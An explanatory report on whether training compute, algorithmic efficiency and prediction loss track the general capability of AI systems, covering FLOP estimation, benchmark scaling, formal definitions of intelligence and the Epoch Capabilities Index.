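# Whether Compute and Efficiency Measures Track General Intelligence and Goal Achievement

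## What is being measured, and what it means for one measure to track another

The amount of calculation used to build and run an artificial intelligence (AI) system, called "compute", is much easier to measure than how well the system does what people ask of it. Forecasters, AI companies and legislators therefore often use compute as a proxy for ability. People also use several related measures: how fast an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its problem (run-time complexity), how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance (algorithmic efficiency), and how accurately a language model predicts text.

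Having a high score on one of these measures is not the same thing as being able to achieve goals across many different tasks. Whether the two rise and fall together depends partly on evidence and partly on what the claim means, since people make at least four different claims in nearly the same words. (Some theorists also build economy of resources into the definition of intelligence, in which case part of the link would hold by definition.)

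### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word, and produces new text one token at a time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the several stages of making a language model. In pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The pretraining loss is the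 network's average error on unseen text, and lower is better.

After pretraining, a model can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is meant to fix that. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as tools for web access or a program that lets it plan and act over many steps, and release the result. The parameters normally stay fixed during use, but every token the model writes uses compute, and recent "reasoning" models write many intermediate steps before they answer.

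The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier AI improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these stages it covers.

### Counting the calculation

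The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP count measures the amount of computation, while FLOP per second, the figure chip makers quote, measures its speed.

Nobody counts the operations of a training run one by one. The standard shortcut is

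C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the derivation that most people still use. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. The training procedure then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter contributed to the error. That backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, for a reason that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* spells out. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.) Each layer needs two calculations, one for how the error depends on the layer's own parameters and another for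 how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer before can do the same. Either one is about as large as the forward pass. Two plus four makes six operations per parameter per token.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through a real case, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

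Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. It has less than a sixth of the parameters but took about 1.7 times the compute. Training compute is therefore different from model size, although people sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations, or 7.6 billion FLOP for the 3.8-billion-parameter model. That model would have to generate about ten trillion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute.

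The shortcut ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the others in the passage, which is small for large models processing short texts and grows with the length of the text. In "mixture-of-experts" models, where only part of the network handles any given token, N should count only the active part. Where the developer has not published N or D, outsiders estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips actually reached. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, puts that share at around 30–50% for large runs.

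The European Commission asks developers to estimate their own compute to within 30%. Estimates by outsiders are much less precise. Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence, and the 90% range runs from a factor of 3 either way for the best entries to a factor of 31 for the most speculative, which include GPT-4. The Commission's rules count the compute used to generate private training data, including samples the developer discards, but not the compute used in failed experiments. They also exclude the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a large one and still have a low compute figure, which will weaken any correlation between compute and capability even if the figure is accurate under the rules.

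### Benchmarks, logarithms and log-odds

Compute and efficiency measures are compared with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions or a collection of software bugs to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. So even if compute tracked benchmark scores perfectly, there would still be a gap between those scores and the goals a system achieves.

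Compute figures span too wide a range for an ordinary chart to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, through faster chips, more chips and longer runs. After four years at that rate, the first year's models would sit at about a third of one per cent of the chart's height. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP looks as long as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude and takes about nineteen months at that growth rate.

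Claims that capability rises in a straight line with compute almost always refer to the logarithm of compute, so each further equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has an even gentler slope. If the developer divides compute well between model size and data, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. One measure can therefore always move in the same direction as another and still be a very poor guide to how much the other changes.

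Percentages need a similar correction. Going from 50% to 52% on a test removes one error in twenty-five, while going from 97% to 99% removes two in three, yet both are gains of two points. The second gain is much larger in log-odds. If p is the share of tasks the model gets right, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, and about 4.6 at 99%. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of success, so a model that starts at 50% scores about 75%, 90%, 96% and 99% at successive steps. Plotted as percentages, these scores form the upper half of an S-shaped curve, and progress seems to slow. Plotted as log-odds, they form a straight line, because each step adds the same amount. Epoch AI fits S-shaped curves of this general kind when it relates benchmark scores to compute. Much of the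 argument over whether progress is "slowing" depends on which of these scales the speaker has in mind.

### Four claims in one word

To say that compute tracks capability may mean any of the following.

(a) Among the models that exist, those with more compute tend to be more capable.

(b) Adding compute to a fixed method raises capability.

(c) The measure predicts the capability of models that nobody has built yet.

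(d) The measure still works once people are rewarded for it or limited by it.

To illustrate the differences, suppose the measure is engine size (the volume of the cylinders) and the thing of interest is lap time on a racing circuit. On an open track day, cars with bigger engines will mostly lap faster, which is claim (a). But owners who pay for big engines also pay for good tyres and driving lessons, so the pattern might hold even if the engine contributed little. To establish (b), a mechanic would have to put a larger engine into one car, change nothing else, and time it again. This would show how engine size affects that car's lap time, up to the point where the tyres cannot transmit any more power to the road.

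Neither result establishes (c). In 1977 Renault entered Formula One with a 1.5-litre turbocharged engine that made considerably more power than its rivals' 3-litre engines. Anyone who ranked engines by size would have dismissed it. By mid-1985 every car on the grid had a turbocharger. Bigger engines still made more power than smaller ones of the same type, so (b) remained true, but engine size stopped being a reliable guide to power once the method changed.

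The best example for (d) is Britain's old car tax. For many years it was based on a horsepower figure calculated from the number and width of a car's cylinders. At first this figure was close to the engine's true power. Designers then made cylinders long and narrow to keep the taxable figure down, and engines improved in other ways too. By 1935 a family car rated at 12 horsepower delivered 44. Some of that gap would have opened without the tax, so (c) and (d) both failed here, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. A limit can fail in the same way as a tax. Formula One cut its maximum engine size from 2.5 to 1.5 litres in 1961, but by 1965 the cars were lapping faster than they had in 1960.

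All four claims have counterparts in AI. For (a), Epoch AI reports that benchmark scores are less predictable from compute when models differ in design and data, but remain correlated with it. Its researchers consider the correlation strong enough to estimate a model's compute from its scores when the developer doesn't disclose it. They warn against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

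Testing claim (b) requires an experiment like the one Kaplan and colleagues ran. They trained networks ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters in much the same way, and the loss fell smoothly with scale. But the effect of adding compute depended on how it was used, because returns diminished when they enlarged only the model or only the dataset. Their outcome was prediction error, which doesn't directly measure how well a system achieves goals.

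The same experiments support a modest version of (c), because the researchers could use the early part of a training run to roughly predict the loss after much longer training. It is much harder to use the measure to predict what a different laboratory will build in three years with methods not yet invented.

An example of (d) arose in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is another form of pretraining loss, and let it inform shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now at the rival company Anthropic, objected that a cap on pretraining alone would lead laboratories to scale up reinforcement learning instead, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. Capability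 could then keep rising while the capped number stayed the same, which is the cylinder-width problem again. This is a prediction about how companies would behave, and nobody has yet tried such a cap.

None of these claims guarantees the next. If the developers with the least compute happened to have the best methods, (b) could be true and (a) false. If the richest laboratories hired the best people, (a) could be true even if (b) contributed very little to it. Disputes about compute often look sharper than they are because the two sides are discussing different claims. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page describes more compute, power and data as having "consistently led to better performance". *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the time of use, calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Both may well be right. Epoch's statement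 is about what happened as developers added resources, so it belongs with (a) and (b). Saying that compute "determines" capability is a stronger claim than any of the four, since it would require that little else matter. The paper also describes an emerging view that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening, which needs only a loose correlation that continues to hold for the next batch of models.

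### Who relies on which claim

Forecasters depend mainly on (c). For example, Epoch AI has projected that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. This is a forecast about compute, and it applies to capability only if the link between the two lasts. Laboratories rely on (b), and on (c) within their own recipe, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and they want to know roughly what they will get before they spend the money.

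Lawmakers need the most from a compute measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, though the European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Such a rule has to classify models that do not exist yet, and it gives their developers a reason to keep the compute figure low, so it depends on both (c) and (d).

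## Whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence

Suppose two programs solve the same thousand puzzles, but one needs a thousand times as much compute. Some theorists would call them equally intelligent. Others would call the program that uses less compute more intelligent, because they think intelligence includes using resources efficiently. This choice affects how to interpret evidence about efficiency. If "intelligent" partly means "efficient", the finding that efficient systems are intelligent is partly true by definition.

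### Scoring achievement alone

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave efficiency out. They went through definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and concluded that the common core was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

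where π is the agent, represented as a rule that takes everything it has seen and done so far and gives its next action. The symbol μ stands for an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

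There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. With these weights, an agent that follows the principle will do well on average. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

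Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and Legg and Hutter admit they have no elegant solution to this problem. They offer Υ as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

The formula has no term for resource use. Legg and Hutter considered adding resource limits and rejected this as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already works under them, and its results reflect how well it copes. If they are avoidable, say because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. If a rat could learn and solve problems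 as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They describe getting the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence.

The "superfluous" half of this argument works better for the informal definition than for the formula. In the formula, agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. A machine that spends a century on each move gets the same Υ as one that makes the same moves in a second. One way to bring the limits back is to fix the length of each turn, so that an agent still thinking when the turn ends must act anyway, even if its action is to do nothing. Slow thinking then lowers the agent's reward without an extra term in the formula. Even without this change, the formula accounts for one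 kind of efficiency. Total reward is finite, so an agent that needs many turns to understand its environment will tend to miss some of that reward. Legg and Hutter suggest calling a fast learner "data efficient".

### Dividing by the resources

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, started from Legg and Hutter's measure, let the user choose which goals and environments matter, and then divided by cost. The result is "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", which *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel's later review, gives in full:

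Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × η(Q) × V / Q

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g, stretches of time, and resource amounts Q. ν(μ) reflects how much an environment matters, and γ(g, μ) reflects how much a goal matters in that environment. τ is 1 if the stretch of time makes sense for the goal and 0 otherwise. V is again the expected reward, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses exactly Q units of resources to earn it.

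Dividing reward by resources used (Q) can produce strange rankings. Suppose a careful agent earns 0.9 of the available reward using 1,000 units of resources, and an agent that guesses at random earns 0.1 using one unit. The careful agent scores 0.0009 and the guesser 0.1, so the guesser is rated over a hundred times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter point out that some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. In those environments, the ratio favours the agent that uses the fewest resources.

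The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at a similar ratio using a different measure of achievement, which he set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). All possible outcomes are ranked by how much the agent prefers them, and p is the share that are at least as good as the one it brought about. The agent's optimization power in bits is log₂(1/p). *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later formal treatment, gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the agent has achieved 2 bits.

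In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser argued that a definition of intelligence should account for the resources an agent uses. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.) If two agents can shape the world equally well but one "requires far more resources to do so", the other seems to be doing it more intelligently. He therefore proposed "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition, and admitted that it was still vague.

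A small example shows how much the vagueness matters. Agent A achieves an outcome that only 1 in 2²⁰ (about a million) would match, using 10¹⁸ operations. Agent B achieves a 1-in-2¹⁰ (about a thousand) outcome using 10⁹ operations.

| Basis of comparison | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits achieved | 20 | 10 | A |
| Bits per operation | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | B, by a factor of 500 million |
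| Bits per order of magnitude of operations | 20/18 ≈ 1.11 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 | Tie |
| The same, counting in thousands of operations | 20/15 ≈ 1.33 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | B |
| Bits above blind guessing, if each guess costs a million operations | −20 | 0 | B |

The agents do the same things in every row, so the choice of normalisation decides the ranking. The tie in the third row also depends on the unit. Counting in thousands of operations puts B ahead, and counting in a unit smaller than one operation would put A ahead.

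The last row compares each agent with one that picks outcomes at random, checks them, and keeps the best. A thousand random tries yield about 10 bits, a million about 20, and a trillion about 40. If each try takes a million operations, A used enough operations for a trillion tries and did far worse than random search would have. B used enough for a thousand tries and only matched random search. B therefore may have no skill, even though it scores 500 million times higher than A on bits per operation.

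Bits also have problems as a measure of achievement. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that they measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only a tiny bit better. The philosopher Toby Ord put a related puzzle to Yudkowsky, comparing two tasks. The first is to print ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to print ten million digits that play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, though the task is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because the reader spots the short program at once, and that a mind testing random strings would find it harder. This seems a fair defence of bits as a measure of rarity, but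 it doesn't justify using the ratio of bits to operations. A program that prints ten million zeros might take ten million operations, so it would score about one bit per operation, a hundred million times B's score.

### Having more and needing more

The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense. Hanson preferred a production function, a formula that gives the output for every combination of inputs. Yudkowsky conceded in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, that division was "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second is probably better designed because bits are logarithms, so its outcome is about a trillion times rarer for only twice the work.

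Dividing by resources also penalises an agent for being given more. With blind guessing, each doubling of the number of guesses adds about one bit. An agent that goes from 1,000 guesses to 2,000 rises from about 10 bits to 11, while its bits per guess fall by almost half. By this ratio it has become much less intelligent, even though its method is the same and its result is better. The ratio is highest after only a guess or two.

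A natural reply is that the resources an agent needs should count, rather than those it has or spends. Muehlhauser's word "requires" already suggests this. The measure would then compare the smallest budget with which each agent can reach a fixed level of achievement. Giving an agent more resources can't lower this kind of score, since an agent that needs 1,000 guesses to reach 10 bits still needs 1,000 when 2,000 are available.

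If the reply is sound, agents can no longer be scored with a single number. One agent may need fewer resources than another for easy goals and more for hard ones, and an agent that never reaches the chosen level gets no score. In the example above, B reached 10 bits with few resources, but this doesn't show whether it would ever reach 20 bits, even with more. Yudkowsky fell back on a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. A reader of his post suggested adding scalability, meaning how well a mind uses extra resources. Scalability is arguably the most important part of the curve for judging whether adding compute raises capability, and a ratio taken at one point on the curve leaves it out.

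Even "the same resources" requires a common unit. Goertzel adds memory, time and energy into one number, Q, for simplicity, but the formula doesn't specify how many bytes are worth a second. As an alternative, Goertzel mentions treating each resource as something to minimise alongside the agent's other goals and looking for the best trade-offs. Market prices would supply exchange rates between resources, but Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to set those prices and may set them badly.

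### Coping with too little, and learning from little

The computer scientist Pei Wang includes scarce resources in the definition of intelligence without dividing performance by resources. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) proposes that intelligence means "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Insufficient is stronger than limited. An ordinary program that needs three seconds to sort a list has limited resources, but they are sufficient, because the programmer knew a method and the machine can carry it out. If the user stops the program after two seconds, it usually has no usable result, and running it for longer than three doesn't improve the result. *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes an intelligent system as one with finite hardware that has to handle information nobody prepared it for and goals that can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines.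 Once people have a reliable procedure for a problem, solving it no longer takes intelligence in this sense. Wang thinks this explains why people stop calling something AI as soon as it works.

Wang also answers Legg and Hutter, arguing that although every theory simplifies, a theory of intelligence that assumes unlimited resources leaves out a defining feature of intelligence. In Wang's view, systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and do not necessarily become more like them as their resources grow. If that is right, a theory of the ideal agent may be of little use for understanding what more compute does for a real one.

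For this report, the main weakness of Wang's definition is that it gives a condition for being intelligent but no scale, so it can't rank one system against another. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) argue that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition, which would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts.

François Chollet does divide, but by information. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

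value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the intelligence score is the average over tasks. Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and value is how much that matters to whoever is measuring. Priors are what the system already knew about the solution when it started, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest behaviour that fits the training examples would supply. Chollet expresses all of these information terms as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

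Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.7. The first scores 0.8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2 and the second 0.8/(0.1 + 0.7) = 1, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A system that starts with the whole solution built in has a generalisation difficulty near zero, so it scores almost nothing however well it performs. Chollet designed the measure this way because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

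Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't include compute, though he lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions for particular uses. A learner that picks up a new game from three examples could therefore outrank one that needs three thousand, even if the first uses a warehouse full of chips and the second runs on a phone. Halving a training method's compute and changing nothing else would leave the score the same, whereas halving the data it needs would raise the score even if the compute doubled. So although Chollet puts efficiency at the centre of intelligence, his definition doesn't support including efficiency in compute.

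Chollet says many definitions of intelligence may be valid and presents his as useful for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. The doubt is plausible because an expert may have learned slowly yet now solve problems no one else can.

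### Four hard cases

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine is intelligent if the table lets it succeed in a huge range of environments, and they "simply do not care" how absurd the method is. With ten possible observations per turn, a table covering 80 turns would need an entry for each of 10⁸⁰ histories, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

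The lookup table's efficiency ratio depends on which resources are counted. Finding an entry could take very few operations, so the table looks very efficient if only the computation at the time of use counts. It looks very inefficient if the ratio includes memory, as Goertzel's Q does, or the work of filling in the table. Trained AI models raise the same question in a milder form, since a large training run can allow a model to produce answers later with little compute. The table is not intelligent under Wang's definition because it never adapts, and it scores near zero under Chollet's because it had all its skill at the start.

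Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, rates very differently under different definitions of intelligence. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible Υ, but no computer can run it. Goertzel's ratio is undefined for AIXI because no finite Q would be enough. A cut-down version called AIXItl is computable in principle and searches all programs up to a set length and running time before each action. At a length of 100 bits, that means more than 10³⁰ programs per action, so its ratio would be positive but tiny. AIXItl might score well on Chollet's formula, which ignores computation, because it could learn a great deal from few observations. Wang's reply to Legg and Hutter was largely about AIXI, which falls outside his definition because it assumes unlimited resources.

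Suppose a genius always gives the right answer but takes a thousand times as long as anyone else, either because its hardware is slow or because its method needs more steps. Bits per second would penalise both, and it would reward any machine for having a faster chip. But, as a remark in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* puts it, "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold". Bits per operation ignores hardware speed and penalises only the longer method. Υ ignores both, unless the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. On Wang's view, a judgement of the genius depends largely on whether it can cope with insufficient time by offering a rough answer when a deadline comes early. If it has nothing to offer until the full calculation ends, it is behaving like the sorting program.

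*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* argues that Legg and Hutter's informal definition seems to cover too much, since a gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making the person more intelligent. A commenter replied that the money is part of the environment's state. Legg and Hutter's formula places the same agent in every environment, and the agent brings only its way of choosing actions. The post's author granted that this might answer the objection to the formula, but thought charisma and physical strength were harder to assign to the environment because they seem to belong to the person. The author suggested that intelligence helps an agent both choose its plans and carry them out, while money mainly helps with carrying them out.

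If intelligence is measured by a ratio that counts dollars as resources, a billionaire would become less intelligent by spending freely, which is no better. Chollet's score wouldn't change unless the money bought relevant information.

In Legg and Hutter's scheme, an agent's hardware limits which rules for choosing actions it can carry out, so more compute can mean more intelligence, whereas more money cannot. A program with money can rent processors, however. An evaluator who gives an AI agent a budget for cloud computing therefore has to decide whether the rented machines are part of the agent or part of its surroundings, and the agent's measured intelligence may depend on that decision.

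### What is left for evidence to settle

Ratio definitions equate intelligence with achievement divided by resources. If a better method produces the same achievement with half the resources, intelligence doubles. To this extent, efficiency tracks intelligence by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

However, the stipulation applies only to efficiency over the same tasks and resources as the definition. A published efficiency gain usually concerns one benchmark or one kind of training. Whether it carries over to other goals is an empirical question, and so is whether the savings lead to greater achievement. A company that needs half the compute for the same model may use the savings to build a better one, or it may simply spend less.

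The ratio definitions also reverse the relationship between training compute and intelligence. In the earlier invented example, every tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of success, so moving from 90% to 99% takes a hundred times the compute and doubles the log-odds. Measured as log-odds per unit of compute, the 99% model is about one-fiftieth as intelligent as the 90% model. That result might be acceptable to someone who wants to know how efficiently each model uses its compute, but it would badly mislead a lawmaker who wants to know what a system can do.

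It therefore seems better to treat achievement and resource use separately, reserve "capability" for achievement, and ask how it changes with the resources used. Anyone who prefers a ratio can still calculate it afterwards, but a ratio alone doesn't show whether an agent achieved a lot with many resources or very little with almost none.

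## How general capability and achieved goals are measured

Capability has no natural unit, so comparing it with compute requires first converting test results into a scale. People often summarize overall AI progress with one of two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and the time horizon expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete.

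### Fitting one scale to many tests

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. At first almost every model scores near zero, and within a few years almost every good model scores near 100%. Different models also take different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings.

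Their method, on which Epoch AI built the ECI, resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C, gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Put another way, the log-odds of the score are α × (C − D). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so scores climb steeply once ability reaches the right level. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with an ability of 1.5 would score 18% and one with an ability of 2.5 would score 82%.

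A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes from the real scores. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, compares the predicted scores with the real ones, and adjusts all the values together to make the squared errors small. The fit lets researchers compare two models that never took the same benchmark, provided that other models link their benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

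However, the data can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Halving them all and doubling every slope changes nothing either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by hand, giving an easy benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at exactly 150. An ECI of 0 has no special meaning, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

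One ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about 0.04 of the original units in the 2025 fit. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, an extra point adds about one percentage point to a score near 50%. On a benchmark five times as steep, it adds about five, and on one the model has nearly mastered, it adds almost nothing. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By this index, the best public model is already further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

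Small differences in ECI between leading models mean little, because the confidence intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's figures from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 (with an interval of about 152 to 158) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 (about 149 to 157). Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports a weakness in the new version. An S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so someone has to decide how to treat a perfect score.

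### One ability or many

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. They use one because it is simple and works fairly well. It can work only if models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A maths test therefore predicts the order of models on a coding test almost as well as it predicts their order on another maths test.

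Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains once this common factor is removed. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. The first dimension accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models high on it did well at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and relatively badly at vision and very hard maths. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the paper calls this dimension "Claudiness", and the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

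The argument for a single underlying ability starts from the correlations between test scores. If tests of maths, programming and general reasoning rank models in much the same order, the skills they test probably have something in common. Psychologists argue for general intelligence in a similar way from human test scores. The history of language models adds some support, since models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks without being trained for those tasks.

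Epoch calls this the "deep" explanation and contrasts it with a "contingent" one, in which the skills are separate and developers have to work on each, which they do because customers want a model that can do everything. Either explanation would produce about the same benchmark scores. Great skill in one field need not bring skill in another: DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Claudiness also slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths as well. Epoch regards this as weak evidence, which seems right because Claudiness barely stands out from noise.

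Release dates could also explain why scores on different tests correlate. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Models released years apart likewise differ on nearly every test. If two unrelated skills each improved by one unit a year, and models of the same date varied around the trend with a standard deviation of one unit, the correlation between the skills would be 0.75 among models spread evenly over six years but about 0.08 among models from a single year. A correlation of 0.7 across many years can therefore arise without any shared ability. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, so those results will correlate with almost any other test that covers a similar period.

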